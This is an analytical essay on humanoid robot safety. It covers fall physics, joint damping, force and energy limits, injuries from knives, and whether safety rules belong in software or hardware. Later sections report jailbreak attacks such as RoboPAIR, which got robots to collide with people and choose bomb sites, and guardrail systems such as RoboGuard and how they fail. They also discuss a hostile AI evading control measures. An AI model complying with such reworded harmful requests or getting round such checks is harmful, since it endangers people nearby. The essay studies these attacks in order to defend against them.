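Brakes are the obvious thing to borrow from factory arms, and they help in a humanoid's arms, where they can stop a pan or a patient from dropping when the power goes. In the legs they can make matters worse. A humanoid with locked joints topples like a felled tree. If its weight is spread evenly along its height L, the top of its head reaches the floor at a speed of

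v = √(3 · g · L)

If a robot 1.8 metres tall topples like a uniform, rigid rod, its head hits the ground at about 7.3 metres a second, or 26 kilometres an hour. An object dropped from the same height would land at 5.9 metres a second. Starting from a lean of one degree, the robot takes just under two seconds to fall.

Damped joints give way slowly. If the drive connects a motor's windings to one another instead of to the battery, the motor acts as a generator and resists being turned. Roughly, the resisting torque is

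τ = −b · ω

where ω is the joint's speed and b is the strength of the damping. The mechanical power is τ · ω = −b · ω², which can never be positive, so the joint can take energy out of a movement but can't put any in. An attacker who controls the damping can make the robot stiff or slack, but he can't make it swing its fist. The method also works with a dead battery, provided the connection closes by itself when the power fails.

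If damping slows the robot's knees and hips as they fold, its centre of mass might sink 0.6 metres over two seconds. At that average speed of 0.3 metres a second, a 70-kilogram robot has about 3 joules of kinetic energy, compared with about 410 after falling freely through the same height. The damping turns the rest into heat.

That calculation assumes the trunk stays above the feet, but damping doesn't keep it there. A robot that loses power mid-stride will probably still tip over, and very strong damping makes it fall stiffly, like a felled tree. Damping is an inexpensive improvement on safe torque off alone, because it softens some falls and gives an attacker no new way to move the robot, but it doesn't make a standing biped safe to switch off.

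Another approach is to keep people out of reach of a falling robot. Weißhardt, Fröhlich and Feher, in *Safety for Humanoid Robots*, a white paper from the drive maker Synapticon, propose extended safety areas called "fall zones". For a robot 1.8 metres tall that might fall in any direction, the zone would be a circle of about 10 square metres, which is practical in a warehouse but not in many kitchens.

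### The controlled descent and who commands it

A humanoid could lower itself to the floor before switching off, much as a person who feels faint sits down. It would move its weight over both feet, then bend its knees and hips until it reached the floor. This would be a category 1 stop with a long first phase, and it would prevent most of the falls described above.

To sit down, though, the robot needs a stream of motion commands. If the motion controller issues them, the safety component is relying on software that the attacker may already control. If the component issues them itself, it needs a circuit that can move the whole body, which is the output a gate was meant to exclude.

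One way to limit what an attacker could do with that circuit is to store the descent routine in read-only memory, which no software can rewrite, and let the component choose between two sources of commands:

u = s · u_ref + (1 − s) · u_down

The drives receive the motion controller's commands when s is 1 and the descent routine's commands, u_down, when s is 0. If the selector is a hardware switch, an attacker who controls s can make the robot sit down but can't change how it sits. A separate timer can trigger safe torque off after a few seconds, whether or not the robot has reached the floor.

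Even with the program fixed, the movement varies, because the routine has to respond to measurements of tilt, joint angles and pressure under the feet to keep the robot balanced. Someone who feeds it a false tilt reading could make it throw the robot sideways to correct a fall that isn't happening. Limits on torque and speed in the drives would reduce the force of such a lurch, but they would also weaken the robot's response to a real fall.

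The robot also can't sit down safely everywhere. There may be no room on a stair, a patient in the robot's arms changes its balance, and a child may be standing where it is about to sit. Adding cameras to detect the child would make the routine larger and give attackers another input to falsify. Because the routine is in read-only memory, the maker can't correct a mistake with an update. The maker would have to replace the chip, and someone who has the robot in his garage could do the same.

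Despite these faults, a fixed routine is much better than a component that accepts arbitrary motion programs, which would let a software attacker cause any movement at any time. As long as the chip is genuine, the fixed routine limits him to a badly timed descent, or a few seconds of wrong balancing if he also controls the sensors. The component claim is therefore weaker, but we don't have to give it up entirely.

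### A base that stands without power

The dilemma disappears if the robot can stand without power. A humanoid upper body on a wide base with four braked wheels stays upright when its motors lose torque, and brakes in the arms can hold its load. The component can then simply allow or block motion, using safe torque off to cut torque to the motors.

Such a robot can still tip. If the edge of the base is 0.3 metres from the centre and the centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, the robot tips once it leans beyond about 18 degrees. Putting the batteries in the base to lower the centre of mass to 0.4 metres raises the limit to about 37 degrees, but a heavy load at arm's length reduces the limit again. Wheels alone don't prevent a fall, since a robot balancing on two of them like a Segway falls over without power just as a biped does.

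The drawback of a wheeled base is that it can't climb ordinary stairs and may get stuck on a doorstep or a thick carpet, which is much of the reason for building legs. If the aim is a component that nobody can misuse, the wheeled robot seems clearly the better choice for an owner who lives on one floor. A buyer whose house has stairs has to choose between legs and the stronger guarantee against misuse.

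### How Agility moved the safety controller on board

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the American company developed the safety system for Digit, its two-legged robot that works in warehouses and factories. By the third generation, Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell when communication with the controller failed. Deliberately jamming the link would presumably have had the same effect.

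Agility then put a safety controller inside the robot, a small industrial computer separate from the main control system that intervenes when the main system has a software fault or makes a bad decision. The company also added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt before the power goes off or when it loses communication. According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the controller's safety functions meet performance level d. Level d, on the a-to-e scale for machine safety functions, means between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million.

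That figure counts faults and excludes deliberate changes to the controller. It would also be hard to confirm from experience so far, since Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robots have operated for just over 65,000 hours in total.

Even with the onboard controller, Agility kept the robots behind barriers. The Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without them. It detects people nearby and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the robot weighs 129 kilograms, is 1.81 metres tall and will go on sale commercially in late 2027. With a centre of mass at 0.9 metres, it would release about 1,140 joules in a fall. Agility uses the controlled descent to reduce that risk, but the descent depends on a controller that can move the robot.

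### Standards for robots that balance

No safety standard for these robots is finished yet. The main project is ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put completion in mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European version that began in January 2026.

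The draft would not cover the robot in the garage because it excludes household robots and applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It also deals with intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a sustained attack by the owner may count as neither. For household robots, ISO refers to other standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. Prather and Keller found that ISO 13482 calls for designs that minimise instability but relies on wheelchair stability tests.

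Their study group has produced a roadmap rather than a standard. It found no published test methods for the stability of humanoids and proposed several. In one, testers destabilise the robot and measure its recovery time, the force of any impact and the pose it ends in. The group also doubts that failures per hour are the right measure, because a robot whose parts all work as designed can still fall if someone bumps into it at the wrong moment. It recommends also measuring how often the robot succeeds in realistic situations, as makers of self-driving cars do.

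In *Beyond human imitation*, David Brandt, the chief technology officer of Universal Robots, applied the existing scale of performance levels to falls. He concluded that fall prevention needs at least level c in controlled settings and level e, the highest, where a fall could cause serious injury. His company sells robot arms that compete with humanoids, but his reasoning is plausible for a home, where people are close by and may not see the robot falling. Level e allows at most one dangerous failure in ten million hours, which is very demanding for something as complicated as balance.

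China may set binding rules sooner. In the Xinhua article *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 周 and 张 (2026) report that the industry ministry is consulting until 9 December 2026 on plans for mandatory national standards for humanoids. One standard would cover mechanical safety and another would cover ethical design. The announced contents of the ethics standard include privacy, limits on emotional dependence and a tamper-proof identity code for each robot, but they don't cover what a robot should do when a safety component stops it halfway down the stairs.

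## How far weak motors and force limits reduce the harm

A robot too weak and slow to injure anyone wouldn't need a component that judges its actions. If it had one and someone removed it, the robot's arms would be no stronger than before. A weak motor also makes no decisions that an attacker could take over and use against someone.

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, suggest limiting the speed, range of motion and torque of some robots, for example by limiting the grip strength of robots that care for elderly people. They point out that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They take the idea of such limits from computer security, where administrators remove every function a system doesn't need so that an intruder has less to misuse.

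### How to make a joint weak

The simplest method is a low-power motor. Mechanical power is force times speed:

P = F · v

A motor delivering 20 watts can push a hand with 20 newtons at 1 metre a second or, depending on the gearing, with 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram sack, at 0.1 metres a second. A low-power motor therefore can't make a hand fast and strong at once, but it can still give it a slow, crushing grip. The arm can also build up energy during a swing, gaining 10 joules in half a second at 20 watts.

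A torque-limiting clutch between the motor and the limb slips above a set torque, however hard the motor turns. This limits how hard the arm can push, but a long swing can still build up speed. If the clutch in a shoulder slips at 20 newton-metres, the arm can gain up to 30 joules of kinetic energy over a swing of 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees).

Some designers put a spring between the gearbox and the limb. In a collision the spring flexes, so the person feels mainly the mass of the limb and less of the motor and gears. But a spring stores energy, and hostile software could wind it up and release it to move the arm faster than the motor could alone. The spring also doesn't reduce the force of a sustained push.

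Limiting a motor's current limits its torque because the two are roughly proportional. Many drives store the limit as a number in software, which an attacker may be able to change. A designer can instead build a circuit that cuts the current above a fixed level without software. A fuse is a poor substitute because it has to heat up before it melts, and a punch may be over by then.

| Safeguard | After a change of software | After a change of parts |
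|---|---|---|
| Current limit in software | Fails | Fails with a new drive |
| Current limit in the circuit | Holds | Fails with a new circuit or drive |
| Low-power motor | Holds | Fails with a stronger motor and a drive to match |
| Torque-limiting clutch | Holds | Survives a stronger motor, but fails if someone locks or replaces the clutch |
| Spring in the joint | Still softens blows, but can store energy for one | Fails if someone replaces it with a rigid part |

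A designer could also make the gears or tendons so light that a stronger motor would break them. But these parts need spare strength to survive years of ordinary use, and the attacker can use that spare strength. 1X's *NEO* rates the home robot's tendon drives for 100,000 cycles at three times their nominal load.

### Where the contact limits come from

The best-known limits on robot contact come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It sets a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. The limit for a sustained push on the hand or chest is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and the limit for the face is 65 newtons. Robotiq designs one of its robot grippers to the 140-newton limit.

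Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the figures largely to a study at the University of Mainz, which measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain in 29 places on the body. Because tissue tolerates a brief load better, the specification allows at least twice the sustained force for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the face and skull.

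The limits are set where pain begins, so they are cautious for accidents among healthy adults, and a robot that slightly exceeds them will usually cause a bruise at worst. They are less reassuring for children and frail people, who were not in the Mainz study. They are also less reassuring when an attacker can choose where the robot presses and for how long, because a push that is harmless on the chest for a second may be dangerous if held against the throat for several minutes.

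ISO has since moved most of the specification into *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second part of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots. The limits are in Annex M, which ISO labels informative, meaning it offers guidance. The standard excludes household products, robots that lift people and workplaces open to the public. It also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task, can be collaborative. A home humanoid has no single application to assess, since it may carry a towel one minute and a kettle the next. According to Universal Robots, companies rarely apply these limits to humanoids.

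The first part of the standard gives makers a reason to build weak robots. It sorts robots into two classes by mass, maximum force and maximum speed, as IDEC explains. The weaker class has lighter requirements for its control system, usually performance level b according to IBF Solutions, which is two levels below Digit's safety controller.

ISO is preparing a broader standard, *Safety of machinery* (ISO 21260), whose scope includes care and domestic robots. The draft limits the energy of the mildest group of impacts to 0.18 joules per square centimetre.

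### A 4-kilogram arm at two speeds

How hard a moving arm hits depends on its effective mass, the part of the robot's mass that acts at the point of contact. ISO/TS 15066 estimates this as half the mass of the moving parts plus the load. An arm with 5 kilograms of moving parts that carries a 1.5-kilogram pan therefore has an effective mass of 4 kilograms. Its kinetic energy is

K = ½ · m · v²

A 4 kg arm moving at 1.5 metres a second has ½ × 4 × 1.5² = 4.5 joules of kinetic energy, and at 0.5 metres a second it has ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 joules. Cutting the speed to a third cuts the energy to a ninth, so limiting speed is more effective than reducing the arm's mass by the same proportion.

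A person who can recoil doesn't absorb all of this energy. If m_R is the robot's effective mass and m_H is that of the body part it hits, the energy that goes into compressing the tissue is

ΔK = ½ · (m_R · m_H) / (m_R + m_H) · v²

The specification gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms, so the faster arm puts 1.5 joules into a forearm that is free to recoil, and the slower arm puts in 0.17. If the forearm is against a wall and can't recoil, it may absorb nearly all of the moving arm's energy, which is 4.5 joules for the faster arm and 0.5 for the slower one.

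To find the permitted energy, the specification treats tissue as a spring. For a brief impact on the forearm, the permitted force F is 320 newtons, twice the sustained limit of 160. The stiffness k is 40,000 newtons per metre. The most energy the forearm may absorb is then

F² / (2k) = 320² / 80,000 ≈ 1.3 joules

The arm would reach the limit at about 1.4 metres a second, so it slightly exceeds the limit at 1.5 and is well within it at 0.5.

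### Whether useful work fits inside the limits

The NEO's hands can move much faster than that, at up to 8 metres a second according to 1X. At that speed, 1 kilogram of effective mass would carry 32 joules. The company wraps the robot in a soft polymer lattice and covers the joints so that they can't pinch. Padding helps by spreading the force, and Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed if pressure sets the limit. 1X also lists a head injury criterion below 250. Crash testers calculate this number from how sharply and how long a head accelerates, and American car rules allow up to 700. A score below 250 is reassuring about bumps to the head, but the criterion doesn't measure the danger of a squeeze or a stab.

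1X rates each of the NEO's arms for a load of about 8 kilograms, which weighs about 80 newtons. Holding that load 0.6 metres from the shoulder takes 80 × 0.6 = 48 newton-metres of torque, not counting the weight of the arm itself. With the elbow bent and the hand 0.3 metres from the shoulder, the same torque gives 160 newtons, which is more than the sustained limit for the chest. Unitree rates the arms of its basic G1 for about 2 kilograms, so by the same calculation they need to push with only 20 newtons at full stretch and 40 with the elbow bent. A payload rating isn't a maximum, though, and the motors may be able to push harder for a short time.

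An arm with a 2-kilogram payload can set a table and fold laundry. At half a metre a second it would be slow, but many owners could accept that. It couldn't help someone out of bed. The NEO can lift 70 kilograms, which takes about 690 newtons of force, or more than 340 per arm if the two share the load equally. Vermeer and colleagues observe that a robot's usefulness and its capacity for harm increase together. In a home, this conflict is sharpest for disabled people, who may benefit most from a strong robot and be least able to get away from it.

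Legs can be weakened even less, because they have to carry the robot. Unitree lists a maximum torque of 90 newton-metres for the basic G1's knee, enough to push with about 300 newtons at the end of a 0.3-metre shin. The moving body is dangerous too. The NEO weighs 30 kilograms, so it carries about 29 joules at its walking speed of 1.4 metres a second and about 580 joules at its top running speed of 6.2 metres a second. A maker could limit the walking speed and leave out running, but a heavy biped could still fall on someone.

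### When the robot holds a knife

Even a robot that meets every force limit can do serious harm with a knife. The limits assume a fairly blunt surface, because the damage depends on pressure, which is force divided by area. A push of 140 newtons produces a pressure of 14 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 10 square centimetres of padded hand, but 14,000 newtons per square centimetre when applied through a point of 1 square millimetre. Roberta Nelson Shea, an expert on robot standards at Universal Robots, raised the problem in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, asking whether an application would be acceptable if the robot was "wimpy" but was handling a knife.

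In *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (2011), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center studied injuries from sharp tools on a 14-kilogram robot arm. They drove tools including a scalpel, two kinds of knife, scissors and a screwdriver into silicone and a dead pig's leg. In one test, a kitchen knife moving at only 0.25 metres a second went 35 millimetres into a silicone block, with a force of 220 newtons. Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen* reports that many of the wounds would have been deadly.

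The arm's speed at contact explains little of this. With an effective mass of 4 kilograms, the arm would have had about 0.13 joules of kinetic energy. If the force rose steadily to 220 newtons over 35 millimetres, the knife did nearly 4 joules of work on the silicone, and the motors supplied almost all of it after contact. Limiting the arm's kinetic energy doesn't prevent this kind of injury unless something also stops the motors from pushing.

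The team's remedy was collision detection. Sensors in every joint measured torque, and when the software detected unexpected contact, it stopped the arm and let it go slack. With this switched on, the kitchen knife went in less than 6 millimetres, and some tests left no visible injury. Haddadin then held his own arm in front of the robot. According to Live Science, only the fastest stab, at 0.75 metres a second, scratched his skin.

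A test on one volunteer shows that a fast reaction can turn a potentially fatal accident into a scratch. It can't establish a safe speed for everyone, since the volunteer had designed the system and held his arm where it could move freely. A blade takes a moment to enter soft tissue, which gives the robot time to react. A hard blow to the head doesn't allow that time, and Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2008) report that for very rigid head impacts, even perfectly fast detection would not have reduced the measures of injury.

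Collision detection also can't distinguish cutting a tomato from cutting a person. A robot that chops vegetables has to tolerate contact at the blade, so the protection is weakest when the knife is in use. And because software controls the robot's reaction to a collision, the man in the garage may be able to switch it off.

Blunter edges can also break the skin at low energies. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, swung a weighted pendulum with metal edges at pigs' feet, which stood in for human hands. In 1,080 glancing collisions at 1 to 2 metres a second, the lowest energy that cut or grazed the skin was about 0.78 joules for a right-angled edge and 1.1 joules for the edge of a metal sheet 1.6 millimetres thick. Glancing collisions needed more than twice as much energy to injure as square hits had in earlier tests. The slow arm with 0.5 joules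 could therefore cut a hand if it struck squarely with such an edge. The edges tested were unsharpened, and a kitchen knife would presumably need less energy.

Makers could give the robot a grip too weak to hold a knife, but that would make it little use in a kitchen. The owner could still fasten a blade to its arm without changing its motors or code.

### Harms that need almost no force

Some harmful acts take hardly any force, even without a blade. A half-gram tablet weighs about 0.005 newtons. A robot makes the same movement whether it hands a patient the right tablet or the wrong one, so a clutch or current limit cannot block the wrong tablet without also blocking the right one. Opening a gas tap or unlocking the front door for a burglar also takes less strength than many household chores. In the attacks on fuel tanks that Vermeer and colleagues imagine, the danger comes from the explosives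 the robots deliver.

The component could block the wrong tablet only if it knew the prescription, identified the tablet and recognised the patient. Even the danger of opening a gas tap depends on context, because someone about to cook wants it open. Mechanical limits can't supply this knowledge, so a weak robot still needs a component that judges its actions.

Some protection can be built into the house instead of the robot. A locked dispenser can release one dose of medicine at a time, and a gas hob can have a valve that closes when the flame goes out. These devices work whatever software the robot runs, but each protects only against a danger that someone anticipated.

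The man in the garage gains little from using the robot for harms that need little force, such as opening a gas tap, because he can do them himself. A remote intruder gains much more, because the robot lets him do them inside the house, even from another country.

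## How software controls are removed and what hardware changes

Designers can put the rules of a robot's ethical safety component in software or hardware. They can write "never strike a person" into the AI's instructions, or build a circuit that stops an arm from pushing too hard. This choice determines who can change a rule, whether they have to touch the robot to do so, and whether anyone can correct the rule if it turns out to be wrong.

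| Location of the rule | Who can change or evade it | From a distance? | Can the maker correct a bad rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI model's training or prompt | The maker, and anyone who finds the right wording | Yes | Yes, but the model may not follow the new rule reliably |
| An application | The maker, and an owner who installs an altered copy | Yes | Yes, with an update |
| The operating system | The maker, and anyone who gains administrator rights | Yes | Yes, with an update |
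| Signed firmware | Whoever holds the signing key | Yes, if the robot accepts updates over a network | Yes, with a new signed version |
| A separate safety controller | Whoever can load a program into it | Only if a networked part of the robot can load one | Yes, though a technician may have to visit |
| A hardwired circuit | Someone with tools and the robot | No | Only by replacing the circuit |

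Firmware is software that a device keeps in its own chips and runs before anything else. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and a chip can check it before accepting new software.

### What a change of wording achieves

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, and a robot maker can add more rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's words. The researchers whose work Penn Engineering describes recommend clearer system prompt rules and more safety examples in training. They also want checkpoints elsewhere in the robot, because the model receives both its rules and the attacker's request as text and may give the wrong one priority.

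RoboPAIR is a program in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another complies. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 100% of attacks on a self-driving model, a small wheeled robot and a Unitree robot dog. The attacks got robots to block emergency exits, look for weapons and deliberately collide with people. The survey also cites Jones and colleagues, who found that text attacks could make common vision-language-action models produce any movement in their range.

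*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which robots easily rejected commands such as "hit that person" but accepted dangerous requests that were worded differently. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive device.

In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave a robot's AI planner 210 plain requests for harmful tasks in simulation, and about 1% succeeded. When the requests were placed in a ready-made template, 82% succeeded, and with RoboPAIR, 92% did. The model's training would therefore probably stop a man who shouts an order during a quarrel, but probably not the same man an hour later, after he has looked up a wording that works.

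### RoboGuard and its competitors

Ravichandran and colleagues responded by building RoboGuard, a program that checks the planner's output. It contains a second language model that never receives the user's words. This model receives a few general rules, such as not harming people, and the robot's map of its surroundings. It works out what the rules forbid in that place and writes the prohibitions in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "never enter this area". An ordinary program then checks the plan against these prohibitions and replaces the plan if it breaks any.

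In one test, someone told the robot to find a person and run into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a rule against driving into them and blocked the rest of the plan.

In the simulations, RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%. The rate rose to 5.2% when the attacking program could read RoboGuard's internal state and adapt to it. On a real wheeled robot, all the RoboPAIR attacks worked without RoboGuard and none of 35 worked with it, though 35 attacks could all fail even if the true success rate were as high as 8%. The robot still completed all its safe tasks.

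Ravichandran and colleagues proved that any plan RoboGuard lets through satisfies the prohibitions. The remaining failures came from the language model, which sometimes wrote the wrong prohibitions, for instance because it failed to classify a hammer as a possible weapon. When the model did not use step-by-step reasoning, RoboGuard let through 12.8% of attacks in the office simulations instead of 4.3%. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, so an attacker who can hide a person from the robot's sensors can bypass it.

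RoboGuard did less well in an independent comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six such programs in simulated homes, using 300 dangerous instructions and five kinds of attack. Without protection, 47.7% of the attacks ended in the intended harm. RoboGuard halved this to 23.9%, whereas in its developers' own tests it had cut the rate about fortyfold. The home tasks involved dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, while the developers had mostly tested a robot that drives around and inspects things. Rules and maps designed for that kind of robot may not suit one that does household tasks.

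A program called RoboSafe was best at preventing harm, with a harm rate of 5.8%. But it also blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 65% without protection. Its checks also took an average of 23 seconds per task, so a family would soon switch it off. AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules and adds almost no delay, blocked only about 3% of safe instructions, but it allowed harm in 35.6% of attacks, which would leave the brother poorly protected.

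Wang, Wang and colleagues tested two programs both with and without camera images, and both did worse with them. Llama Guard missed 44% of attacks when it checked the plan as text and 66% when it also received a picture of the room. The researchers suggest that a picture full of harmless household objects may make a program more likely to judge a plan safe. This is discouraging because a component that has to tell a hug from a chokehold needs cameras.

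Both studies used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the planner. Newer planners may refuse more often or follow an attacker's plan more competently. The six programs ranked in the same order when the team repeated the tests with DeepSeek-V3.2.

An attacker can't persuade a check that doesn't use a language model. In *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), the user signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and times. If the mission is to deliver a package to room 101 and a sign on the wall redirects the robot to room 103, an ordinary program compares the two room numbers and rejects the change. In 240 preliminary trials without a robot, two AI planners followed the false instruction 109 times, and the program rejected all 109 resulting actions. AuthGuard-R would protect an owner against an intruder's instructions, but it would do little for the brother, because the owner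 signs the missions.

All these figures concern attackers who can only influence what the AI reads. Someone who can change the robot's software can delete RoboGuard.

### A drone maker lifts its own limits

From 2013, the Chinese consumer drone maker DJI used geofencing software and satellite positioning to keep its drones out of places such as airports and prisons. DJI (2025) then announced that from 13 January its apps would show these no-fly zones in the United States as "Enhanced Warning Zones". According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, the app would warn pilots near airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires but no longer stop them. DJI had begun the same change in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier. Pilots only had to connect the app to the internet and tap "Update" to apply the change.

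DJI had sensible reasons. It explained that its zones didn't always match the official American data, and that pilots with official permission, including some who worked for rescue services, still had to wait for the company to unlock their drones by hand. It also pointed out that regulators had never required geofencing, and said that the change in Europe had produced no evidence of increased risk.

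The update channel let DJI correct a rule that was delaying rescuers, but it also let DJI stop enforcing the rule altogether. A robot maker with such a channel could likewise change or disable its safety component, and so could a company that bought the maker or a government that put pressure on it. Buyers who are told that nobody can remove a rule should ask whether the maker can.

Pilots have also removed the limits themselves. DJI describes altered versions of its apps without geofencing or altitude limits, and says it disables them if the user refuses to install the official version. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt* that DJI has warned about a pirated app that lets drones take off in restricted zones and can turn off remote identification, the signal that helps the authorities identify a drone. Once someone has done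 the difficult work of making such an app, others can download it.

### Ethics in the operating system

A robot's operating system controls which programs run and which hardware they can use, so a rule at this level can apply to every application. *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015) proposes putting ethical control here, in an "ethical substrate" between the robot's higher-level programs and its sensors and motors. The substrate would have to approve every planned action and, ideally, every new program.

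Part of their case is that programs that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, a robot looks after a poor patient. One program requires it to take care of the patient's needs. Another records that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any. The robot also stores the facts that it can't give money it doesn't have and that the only other way to get money is to sell drugs, which its rules forbid. Checking each program separately finds nothing wrong, but a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, finds the contradiction when given all the statements together. The substrate could therefore reject the new program before the robot acts on it.

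Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also worry that people could deliberately remove a robot's ethics programs, as terrorists might after stealing a military robot. They compare such programs to the speed limiters in many cars. Because a car drives just as well without its limiter, owners can disable it by following instructions from the internet.

The argument about combinations is convincing for any robot that accepts software from several companies. The argument about theft is weaker, because a thief can erase the operating system and install another. Remote intruders can reach the operating system too, as researchers showed by taking over a Unitree G1 through Bluetooth. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, which develops the same idea, describes the substrate as a part that nobody can remove or modify, but something beneath the operating system would have to enforce that requirement. Govindarajulu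 and Bringsjord admitted that at the time they had no access to the operating systems of any healthcare or military robots.

### Governable AI and the soldering iron

Signatures can provide some of that enforcement. A chip can check the firmware's signature and block an altered version from starting, and the firmware can check the operating system in the same way. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) build a whole safety system on this principle in *Governable AI*, with a self-driving car as their example. They want the system to withstand an AI with unlimited intelligence and the worst possible intentions.

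In their design, the AI runs on one computer and a controller with a security chip runs on another. Only the controller is connected to the steering, motors and brakes. It contains a "rule enforcement module", which receives each command from the AI and either passes it on, changes it to one the rules allow, or does nothing. The module is therefore a safety filter, and anyone who took it over could drive the car.

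To prevent that, the controller accepts a new module or new rules only with a valid signature. The signing keys stay inside chips on USB sticks, and the computers used for signing remain offline. The designers can also require several people to sign, for example three out of five, so that a single thief or dishonest employee can't change the rules.

The proof of safety depends on two assumptions. The first is that nobody can forge a signature, so the module that the controller runs must be the one its developers signed, and the rules it applies must be the ones the authorities signed. The second is that those rules turn every possible command into an acceptable one, whatever state the car is in. If both hold, every command that reaches the car's controls is acceptable.

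The first two steps are useful because they show that an AI can't talk or hack its way past the rules as long as the signatures and the security chip remain secure. The last step assumes a solution to the hardest problem, which is writing a formal rule that separates every assault from every rough-and-tumble game. Nobody has written such a rule, though one like "slow down for obstacles" may be easy to write. The paper's list of points an attacker might target also omits the sensors, even though the rules depend on their measurements.

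The assumption that matters more for the man in the garage is that attacks come only through software and networks. The paper's own example of an excluded hardware attack is soldering the AI's output directly to the circuits that control the actuators, which is what he might do. Wang, Liang and colleagues are open about this limit. It is reasonable for their purpose, since they mainly fear a hostile AI, and a car's AI can't physically rewire the car. A humanoid's AI has hands that might let it rewire the robot, so the assumption is less safe there even when the threat is a hostile AI.

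The tests were small. GPT-4o-mini planned routes on maps and succeeded in 90% of attempts with 9 squares, 70% with 25 and 10% with 49. It always succeeded when the module sent forbidden steps back for another try. In other tests, the controller refused to load an altered module and blocked a hostile program that tried to reach the actuators. The tests show that well-known security tools work as usual in this arrangement, but they didn't cover what happens after somebody opens the case.

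### A separate controller and a circuit without software

A separate safety controller, like the one in Agility's Digit, has its own processor and memory, so an intruder who takes over the robot's main computer doesn't automatically gain control of it. The controller can also be much simpler than the AI it supervises, which makes it easier to check. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a common arrangement in robotics in which a capable but unpredictable controller runs the machine only while a monitor confirms that safety can still be enforced. Otherwise, a simple, well-understood controller takes over.

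This protection depends on how the two computers communicate. If the main computer can load new programs into the safety controller, an intruder can still change the controller remotely, with one extra step. Someone also has to decide who may override the controller. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of AI for factory robots, lists the criterion that only authorised operators may do so, after the robot has verified their identity. A factory can give that authority to a trained supervisor, but in a home the obvious candidate is the owner, who in this case is the attacker.

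A hardwired circuit contains no program to replace. Barez argues for safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right", including a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. A circuit can provide the brake, as well as fixed limits on current and speed. The zones are harder to build this way because finding the people almost certainly takes software.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) calls it an open question whether safety can move from software into hardware. It suggests sensors that authenticate their data and circuits that detect tampering. Designers can clearly build force limits into hardware, but recognising that a tablet is the wrong one needs a program complicated enough to contain mistakes, wherever they put it.

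### One robot and a thousand robots

A simple cost model shows how much hardware helps:

total cost = development + N × cost per robot

Development is what the attacker spends to find a method that works, and N is the number of robots he wants to change. As an invented example, suppose development costs £50,000 for either a software or a hardware attack. Changing each robot's software then costs £1, because the attacker sends a file, while changing its hardware costs £2,000 in parts, labour and travel.

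| Robots changed | Attack on software | Attack on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50,001 | £52,000 |
| 1,000 | £51,000 | £2,050,000 |
| 10,000 | £60,000 | £20,050,000 |

The hardware attack costs only 4% more than the software attack for one robot, but 40 times as much for a thousand. An attacker with £100,000 could change 50,000 robots through software but only 25 through hardware, and he would have to get hold of each one. That takes time and gives owners and the police a chance to notice. Hardware protection therefore mainly prevents mass compromise by a remote intruder.

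Hardware protection does less to stop the man in the garage, who wants to change one robot he already has. If he has to find the method himself, the extra £2,000 hardly matters beside the £50,000 development cost, and he may not count his own time as a cost. If somebody else has published a method, his development cost falls to almost nothing, and he pays £1 for the software attack or £2,000 for the hardware attack. In that case hardware may put him off, since few people would spend £2,000 and several days over a quarrel. The protection shrinks again if someone starts selling a £100 replacement part that anyone can fit.

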